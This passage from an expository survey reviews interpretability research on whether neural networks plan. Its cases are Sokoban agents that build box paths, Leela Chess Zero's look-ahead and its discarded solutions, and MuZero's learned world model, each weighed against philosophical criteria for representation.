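Sokoban is a computer puzzle about a warehouse keeper who must push boxes onto target squares. The keeper moves one square up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square further if nothing is in the way. The keeper can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. Most researchers use levels with four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares, with walls around and between them.

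A player who always pushes the box nearest to a target will often get stuck. That box may block the only corridor to another box, or take the only target that another box could have reached. No later move can repair such a mistake, so it helps to work out the consequences of a push beforehand.

Carvalho and Nolfi's robots had to act on markers they could no longer see, but a Sokoban network receives the whole board as input before every move, with all the walls, boxes and targets. The input leaves out only what will happen later, such as where a box will be in twenty moves or which way the keeper will push it from there.

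### Learning without a simulator

A classical planning program has a simulator, which computes what the board would look like after any move. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that had no simulator. They used model-free reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training makes the moves that lead to more points more likely. The network gained ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it put on a target. It lost one point for taking a box off a target and a small fraction of a point for every move.

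Each of the network's three layers arranges its activations in a grid like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the input with activations from that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and its activations carry over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier computation.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of test levels that were not in its training data. A rival design with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. Guez and colleagues had trained their network on levels with four boxes. When they tested it with seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent.

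Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when given more time before it acts. To test the last of these, they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move in a level. It then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. This counts against the simplest kind of cached response, which would be complete after the network had processed the board once. But a network that gradually improved a rough guess could also benefit from waiting, without working out the consequences of any move.

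### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and noticed that the keeper often walked in a loop, returning to its starting square without touching a box. Every step costs points, so one would expect training to eliminate such loops unless they were useful. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that they gave the network more time to compute, and several results support this:

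- Most of the 13,702 loops they recorded began within the first five moves of a level.
- Six steps of forced waiting at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops.
- When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the keeper made the same next 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- When they trained new networks in which waiting cost less than moving, the networks replaced many of the loops with waiting.

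Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In levels that the network could solve only after six waiting steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. Training may simply have favoured loops in the kinds of position where immediate pushes tended to go wrong, which would not require the network to represent its plan as unfinished.

### Reading the plan

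Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of this design. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to read two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the keeper will next step onto it, if it ever does
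- the direction in which the keeper will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Both facts depend on what the network does later, so Bush and colleagues could label the training examples only after a level had ended. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than a similar probe given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the probe given the board but hardly improved the one given activations. The comparison shows that the network brings information from distant parts of the board to each square, but it doesn't rule out that a more powerful probe could work out the route from the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues' own probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

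When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a short corridor, which would have failed because the box would have sealed the corridor and kept the keeper from reaching another box. A few passes through the layers later, the arrows followed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two routes led to the same target until one switched to a free target. Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen, but not how often.

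Bush and colleagues also changed the board in ways the network had not seen in training. When they removed the keeper, the network still formed routes between boxes and targets, although some later vanished. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the network adapted less consistently and sometimes kept to the old one. They suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

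As with the moved wall in the maze, a learned link between layouts and moves could explain a sensible next push, but it would not by itself explain why the probes detect a whole new route before the keeper follows it.

### Writing a different plan

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the required direction at the first square of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

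| What they rewrote | First layer (%) | Second layer (%) | Third layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Keeper's route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, but the probes' patterns did much better. Bush and colleagues wrote only the first step of the long route, then used the probes to find that the network had filled in the rest. Directly nudging the keeper's next move would not have made the network fill in the route.

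Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, in which they changed the planned direction of a single push. The box moved in the new direction 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failures came from changes that would have led to an obvious dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. The changed direction evidently influences the next push but doesn't fully control it, as one would expect if the network's choice also depends on the rest of the board.

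Changing the keeper's planned direction worked only 7.1 per cent of the time in these levels, or 20.7 per cent by the more lenient measure. This seems inconsistent with the high rates in the first row of the table. The likely reason is that the keeper's route usually depends on which box it must push next. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the boxes needed the same pushes whichever way the keeper walked, so the change did not conflict with the rest of the plan.

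### How a path grows

Probes can show that a plan is there, but not how the network makes it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the calculation through the weights of the network from the 2024 study. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, which is a map of one quantity over the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of paths. A "box down" channel, for example, is strongly active on squares from which the keeper will push a box down.

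Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier push is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

To check that the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could compute from the previous board. The success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

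The network builds a path by repeating a few learned operations:

1. It starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the keeper.
2. It extends each segment by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Continuing straight produces a stronger activation than turning.
3. When a segment runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative and spreads back along the segment, weakening it.
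4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In one level, a path growing backward from a target reached a square where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on and met a wall, then turned and met another. Negative activation spread back from the second wall to the point of choice, and the path took the other branch, which led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations near the second wall positive instead, the network didn't backtrack, and the finished plan went through the wall. They made the same kind of change in 512 levels, wherever a path was fading next to a square with negative activation. The change kept the path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other functions.

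The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search among competing plans, because the researchers could find no value assigned to each plan. In later work, they argue that the strength of a path's activation acts as its value, though oddly this value ignores the path's length. In one test, they gave the network two half-built paths, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, even though every move lowers the score. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Normally a short path wins because it takes fewer steps to complete, so the network can favor it without comparing lengths.

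Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and operations. This solution is probably common among networks of this design, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not analyze any other design this way.

### Boards that are too large

The part of the network that chooses a move accepts only 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. To test larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The rest of the network could then solve some much bigger puzzles without further training. But it failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 or more, no matter how long they let it wait.

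This happens because a path's activation fades as the path gets longer. If each new square received 90 per cent of the previous square's activation, for example, 35 per cent would be left after ten squares but only 4 per cent after thirty, which is too little to hold the path together. Training on small boards would not reward stronger activation. On one 40-by-40 board, the paths stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares.

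Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, as well as the 40-by-40 board. A factor of 1.4 was too high for that board, and the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The partial repair suggests that the original network could extend a path correctly on a large board but could not maintain it over a long distance, much as a person who knows how chess pieces move may still lose track of a long variation.

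### Is the plan a stand-in?

Haugeland's first condition requires something that isn't reliably present, and a push twenty moves away meets that condition. The board contains all the information needed to solve the level, as Facchin could object, but it doesn't determine which of two equally good routes the network will take. In such cases, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network keep to one of the routes by rewriting its activations.

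The second condition is that something stands in for the absent thing and guides behaviour. The experiments with rewritten plans support this, but a sceptic might say that a "box right" activation is only an instruction to push any box on that square to the right. Instructions aren't true or false, and a board full of them looks rather like a set of cached responses. However, the network works out these instructions afresh for each level, and a wall some distance away can change them. A route can also be wrong about what is possible. A walking route drawn across a river with no bridge shows the walker where to go, but it also wrongly implies that the river can be crossed there. The route down the corridor that the box would have sealed was wrong in a similar way.

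Of the conditions, the plan most clearly meets the third, a systematic scheme. An activation in the "box down" channel stands for a downward push, and moving it to another square changes where the push starts. The same activation in another channel stands for a push in another direction. Some channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, but each channel's shift is the same at every square.

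Keeping a plan between moves saves the network work, although it could start again from the visible board each time. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared networks that carry activations over between moves with networks that don't, giving both about the same amount of computation per move. The networks that carried activations over performed better and needed fewer layers. Probes like Bush and colleagues' showed that a two-layer network began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. A stored plan isn't indispensable, though, since an ordinary network without memory solved 96 per cent of the test levels in Guez and colleagues' study.

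### A model of the game or only of paths

A plan could meet all three of Haugeland's conditions without coming from an internal model of the game. Bush and colleagues think the network has an implicit model, because its grid of activations can represent future actions and predict their relevant effects. Cifuentes also writes that there is growing evidence that model-free agents learn such models. But the original theorem about general agents doesn't settle whether this network has one, because the network has only one goal and can't free a box that is stuck in a corner.

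The weights are better evidence. The operation that extends a path takes a box's position and the direction of a push, and marks the square where the box would end up. If a wall is in the way, the result is negative. This corresponds to an entry in the maze table. The network produced the plan that went through a wall because researchers had falsified such an entry. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say they have found components of a transition model, a model of how each action changes the situation.

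But the network has no single representation of what the whole board would look like after a given push. It treats each box separately, and Sokoban is hard mostly because boxes get in each other's way. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the network revised its routes to avoid a blocked corridor and a target that another box needed. This suggests that it takes some account of how boxes interfere with each other, but nobody has traced how. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain what makes it switch from one box to another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

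The network therefore seems to have an internal model of how a single box can travel, but it may have only cached responses for how boxes interfere with one another. One test would be to write a false route for one box into the activations, so that this box would block a corridor that a second box needs. If the network models the interaction, the second box's route should change before either box has moved, even in layouts unlike any from training.

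## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores what it finds

The Sokoban network learned by trial and error and could extend its plan from one move to the next. The network in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network, learned instead from the results of a search program that applied the rules of chess. It carries no activations over between moves, so any look-ahead (using information about later moves to choose the present one) has to happen in a single pass through the layers.

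### Learning from a search

In ordinary play, Leela combines its network with a search. The network has two main outputs: a policy, which gives a probability to every legal move, and an evaluation, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search tries out lines of play again and again. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

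Here P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a factor that grows slowly. Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The rules of chess determine the position after each move, and the search scores checkmates exactly.

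The policy then trains on the search results. If 600 of the search's 800 tries begin with the same move, training pushes the policy towards a probability of 0.75 for that move. The target covers only the first move, not the continuations that made it good or bad.

For the experiments described here, researchers switched off the search and let the policy choose moves alone. It still plays well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention a player based on a slightly smaller version of the network that reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs. The policy's good moves could come from look-ahead inside the network, or from cached responses that reproduce what the search found in similar positions.

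### The square where the third move lands

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token. It has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and it scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

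The researchers looked for positions in which simple habits would probably fail. From about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that a much smaller network had little chance of solving and for which Leela found every move the player needed. The smaller network has 390,000 parameters, while Leela has roughly 100 million. About 22,500 puzzles remained, each with one winning line. In one of them, White's knight moves to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both sides.

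The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but that the small network hardly responded to. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from the altered board. Patching had the largest effect at the altered square in the early layers and at the first move's landing square in the late layers. In the layers between, patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

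This information has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Each attention head has 4,096 numbers, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information passes between the two. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the number for that pair of squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

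Other heads connect squares according to how pieces move. The 29 "rook heads", for example, mostly connect squares that a rook could travel between. In the puzzle with the mate on h4, a rook head could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads that matched the piece due to arrive there. They left open the link to the square the piece would come from, so the network could still take account of the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

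Finally, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it isn't an estimate of how well one could predict Leela's later moves in an ordinary game.

The results were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. These made up only 17 per cent of the set, because so many puzzles begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. The opponent's reply also had little effect of its own in the patching experiment, perhaps because it was usually obvious.

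The patches partly meet Harding's misrepresentation condition, since they made Leela treat a winning line as if it failed, though it still worked on the actual board. But Jenner and colleagues did not show that inserting a different third move makes Leela choose a first move to suit it, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban. The evidence that these activations matter is therefore stronger than the evidence about exactly what they represent.

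### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also read the seventh move's square more accurately from Leela than from a random network. Its accuracy was still low, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

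L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. Its activity depended more on the pattern of squares than on how far ahead a move was. It responded most strongly when two moves in a row landed on the same square, as in a capture and recapture, and the next landed elsewhere. This could be a general method that works at several distances, or a detector for a common tactical pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

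A further experiment used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether Leela compares lines, and this result suggests that it does. The result is also hard to explain on the simplest cached-response account, because a direct link from a position to a move would not depend on the follow-up to a rival move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Leela's network with simpler, more interpretable components and also found signs that it reasons in parallel.

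### Solutions that disappear

These studies mostly used puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) examined its failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. To read a move from each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations on to the policy output. They could then have the network play chess using each layer as if it were the last.

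In a tournament between the layers, layer 5 earned a rating of 993 and layer 10 only 1082. Layer 13, the second to last (numbering starts at zero), reached 1670, and the full network 2268. Most layers therefore play weak chess. The top-ranked move also changes across layers, often from a greedy capture to a check and then to something better, so the network isn't simply growing more confident in an early choice.

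Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if one of Leela's middle layers picks the right move but the last layer does not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela could complete the solution if given the first move.

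The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela's final choice is a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check, in 68.3 per cent. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player. The network's evaluation output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after Leela's choice in 97 per cent of cases, but it is only this accurate when the network receives the position after the move as input. Given the starting position of the puzzle, the network outputs an average win probability of 21.6 per cent.

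Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the third move's landing square still had an outsized effect. Cutting the link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Leela was evidently still processing the winning line in most of the positions where it played a different move.

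### A rook sacrifice, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, White's queen on f2 and rook on g3 share a diagonal with Black's queen on h4. If the rook moves without giving check, Black's queen can take White's. But if the rook captures on g7, it gives check, which Black has to answer. Black takes the rook, and White's queen then takes Black's. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, rates White about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice. Leela instead moves its king to f1, after which Stockfish rates White two and a half pawns behind.

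| Move | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 6 (%) | Layer 10 (%) | Layer 12 (%) | Layer 13 (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7, check | 35.0 | 64.6 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 31.6 |
| Queen takes a7 | 52.4 | 29.9 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| King to f1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 30.4 | 53.0 |

The queen capture leads at layer 1, but from layer 2 to layer 13 the sacrifice has more than half the probability. The king move has hardly any probability before layer 12 and overtakes the sacrifice only in the final layer. Yet Leela's evaluation output, given the two resulting positions, puts White's chance of winning at 99.5 per cent after the sacrifice and 0.9 per cent after the king move.

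The sacrifice was already the top choice at layer 0, with 53 per cent, before the network had done much to relate one square to another. A crude preference for captures is enough to explain that. Look-ahead may have strengthened the move later, but a correct choice in a middle layer doesn't show that look-ahead found the sacrifice and something else then suppressed it.

Sandmann and colleagues estimated how often Leela's look-ahead supported a solution that the final layer then rejected. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. When they cut the link in L12H12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting the equivalent link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, since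 the information can travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead often supported a solution that was later rejected, but not that it did so in all 8,648 puzzles.

### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. To measure this preference, they used the hand-written terms that an old version of Stockfish used to score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each term on average. The middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

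The researchers then worked out which direction in the activations made Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Random pushes of similar size helped much less.

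However, the same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, where there was no forgotten solution to recover. The push may partly work by making Leela play more aggressively in general, which would help because puzzle solutions are so often checks, captures and sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues found that Stockfish terms that distinguish such moves well do tend to be more effective for steering, but that the term for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this alone would predict. A preference for safety is therefore a plausible main cause of the forgetting, though nobody has traced how the network implements it.

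To check whether Leela's training had rewarded the wrong answer, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its tries to the correct move, so the training target would have favoured the sacrifice if these positions had come up. Most likely they never did, and the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary positions.

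Discarding some of the moves found in earlier layers seems useful. Taking Leela's move from layer 13 instead of the final layer would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that Leela now solves. The tournament showed that it would also lower Leela's rating in full games by about 600 points.

### Influence without control

Haugeland required a stand-in to guide behaviour, and the forgotten puzzles show that a stand-in can do this without deciding the move. In one of them, a mate in two, the correct move has a final probability of 5.8 per cent, so Leela never plays it when set to choose the most probable move. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the single link in L12H12, the probability fell to 1.0 per cent. If Leela instead chose moves at random according to these probabilities, the cut would make it find the mate about a sixth as often. The information about the later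 move therefore still affects the output, even though a stronger influence outweighs it.

This case resembles that of the imagined agent in the maze, which has both a model and a habit strong enough to override it. It differs from cases where a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Someone who saw only Leela's moves would conclude that it cannot look one move ahead to a checkmate, and would often be wrong about what happens inside it.

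A correct move in an easy puzzle is poor evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues discarded most of their 900,000 puzzles as too easy, including many that a network with 390,000 parameters could solve. They claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they chose positions where they expected to find look-ahead. Nobody has measured how much of Leela's strength in ordinary games depends on it.

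### Chess by stored evaluation

According to a rival account, networks like Leela's play well because training has stored the results of past searches in their weights. In the clearest precedent, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations. The network came close to grandmaster strength without any search during play. "Amortized" means that the heavy computation is done in advance, so that each later decision takes little computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) likewise describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

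Stored evaluation can explain some abilities better than look-ahead does. The same paper reports that a later network from Leela's developers recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely because the stronger side cannot break through. Looking a few moves ahead would not reveal this, because little changes in those moves. A network probably has to learn what fortresses look like.

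However, the storage cannot be literal. Ruoss and colleagues themselves call brute-force memorisation of chess "futile", even at a large scale, because there are far too many positions. The network has to treat new positions like similar old ones, so the serious version of the rival account is that Leela has learned very fine distinctions between types of position. Jenner and colleagues altered boards so that, as with the moved wall in the maze, a small change made the old move wrong, and Leela abandoned it. But they had selected changes to which Leela responded and the small network did not, so the results cannot show how reliably Leela handles such changes. A large enough store of fine distinctions might also explain its response.

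The importance of the third move's landing square isn't decisive either, because a network that had learned to recognise a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate on h4 would also need to check h4. The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain as pattern recognition. No rook stands on h4 when Leela chooses its first move, yet the choice depends on information flowing out of h4 along a rook's lines, and much less on information flowing along a bishop's. The network seems to be computing what a rook on h4 would do. This is a small part of a model of chess, like the operation in the Sokoban network that marks where a pushed box would end up.

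The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Training on the results of a search rewards a network for matching those results, however it does so. When a position resembles many others, a cached response is enough. In a sharp position, where moving one pawn to a different square can change the right move, working out a few consequences may take up less of the network than storing every exception. The forgotten puzzles suggest that Leela does both, and that its final layers tend to favour the cached response when the two conflict.

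## Counterfactual states: moves never played and suppositions known to be false

A chess player who considers a queen sacrifice and then rejects it has reasoned about a position that will never exist. Leela's full program does this thousands of times a minute, but its search uses the rules of chess to generate each position. DeepMind's MuZero searches in much the same way but without the rules, so it has to learn what each move leads to, including the moves it goes on to reject. A user can give a language model another kind of counterfactual by asking it to suppose something that contradicts its training, for example that Paris is in Italy. Language models have no component built for simulating counterfactuals.

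### Searching without a simulator

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used the rules of a game in three places: to compute the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to stop searching when the game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight boards in Go, into a set of activations called a hidden state.
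- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value, which estimates how well things will go from there.

In symbols, with s for hidden states, a for actions, r for rewards, p for policies and v for values:

s⁰ = h(observations), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

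To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies h to the real board, then g once for the move and once for the reply, and then f to the result. The search repeats this 800 times before each move in a board game and 50 times in an Atari video game. It chooses which lines to explore with nearly the same formula as Leela's search.

MuZero's dynamics function is very close to Clark and Grush's emulator. It takes an action as input, and after the first step it runs without any signal from the game. The search excludes illegal moves only for the next move in the actual game, so further ahead it can simulate putting a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won.

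MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best earlier Atari program, which had no model, in 42 of 57 games.

### Hidden states that need not show the board

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of recorded games. The program encoded the first position and then applied the dynamics function five times, using the actions that the player had really chosen. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimised the sum, over these steps, of

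(reward error) + (value error) + (policy error)

The reward target came from the game, and the policy target came from the search. In board games, the value target was the final result. No term in the training loss compares a hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

Two boards with the same value and the same good moves could therefore share a hidden state without making the model's predictions worse. A hidden state could even correspond to no possible situation. Suppose an action leads to a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, with equal probability. A model that always predicts an in-between state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts a win or a loss at random, with the true probabilities, has an average squared error of 0.5, because it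 is wrong half the time. The first model has the lower error and predicts the correct average value, although the state it predicts never occurs.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero-style training has this bias when the model is stochastic. They also prove that a deterministic model, like the original MuZero's, can be enough to predict values one step ahead even when the environment is partly random, so the in-between state does no harm for that purpose.

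In practice, the hidden states do reflect some of the world's structure. For *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car's real situation consists of its position and speed. When the researchers plotted the hidden states for all these situations, they found a bent and stretched version of the same two-dimensional layout, although training had never rewarded the network for reproducing it. The stretching separated situations with different values.

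They then compared two ways of following one successful run. The representation function computed a hidden state from each real observation, while the dynamics function started from the first observation and predicted the rest. The two paths should have matched, but the predicted one drifted into a different region, so the same car position on the hill had different hidden states depending on whether it was observed or predicted. The prediction function takes both kinds of state as input and can learn to give them the same value, which makes the mismatch less important. The two states would then be different representational vehicles with some of the same content. But a probe trained on hidden states from real observations could easily fail on predicted ones.

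Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero, a network that redraws the board or screen from a hidden state. In Gomoku (five in a row) and Go on a small board, the redrawn boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurred after twenty. The Atari pictures were worse. In Breakout, where the player must keep a ball in the air, the decoder often failed to show the ball even before any imagined move. These results probably overstate how much of the game the original MuZero's hidden states preserve, because the decoder was trained together with the rest of the program, which pushed the hidden states to keep information about the picture, and the original was trained without a decoder.

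Guei and colleagues also decoded a search from a game of Gomoku. The decoded boards were clear for legal imagined moves but blurred for illegal moves and for moves after the end of the game. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had won, and the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, so the hidden states still carried the result even without a clear board.

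### Lines the agent would not play

Because the training games contain only moves that MuZero made, the dynamics function should be less reliable for other moves. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?* with three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They had the simulator for each task, so they could compare the rewards MuZero predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

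MuZero's predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse further ahead, even for the actions it would normally take. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four in the others, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. In all three tasks, the prediction error tended to be larger for less likely sequences.

To test how this affects planning, they replaced the learned value at the end of each imagined line with the result of random play inside the model, so that success would depend more on the model. They also ran the search without the policy's advice, treating all actions as equally promising. With the learned model, search without advice worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. Search with the policy's advice improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks,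 but by less than search with the real simulator did, and it never beat the policy alone in Breakout.

He et al. conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions that MuZero would probably take, where the model is more accurate. They suspect that MuZero succeeds less because it plans with the model than because the model gives it a richer way to represent values and policies.

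The results for Go are more favourable. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and it played about as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. Such a long search must reach many positions that were not in MuZero's training, so the dynamics function had evidently learned something general about the effects of moves. In Atari games, by contrast, the benefit of longer searches levelled off after about 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues also found that longer searches kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but that searches of several thousand simulations made MuZero worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

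Averaging explains part of MuZero's success in Go. The search scores a move by the mean value of the positions it leads to, so if the model's value for one position is 0.2 too high and its value for another is 0.2 too low, the errors cancel. Guei and colleagues measured this effect and found that the mean was much more accurate than the individual values.

The findings from Go and from the three simple tasks don't conflict, because the policy and the learned values still guided MuZero's search in Go. Together, they suggest that the model handles plausible alternatives well, at least in board games, and far-fetched ones badly. That is enough for a player that only needs to compare sensible moves. We would also expect this from an agent with a single goal, to which the theorem on general agents doesn't apply.

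### What would happen and what would have happened

MuZero's model computes what would happen if MuZero took a given action now. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the stricter question of what would have happened on a past occasion if one decision had been different, given what actually happened.

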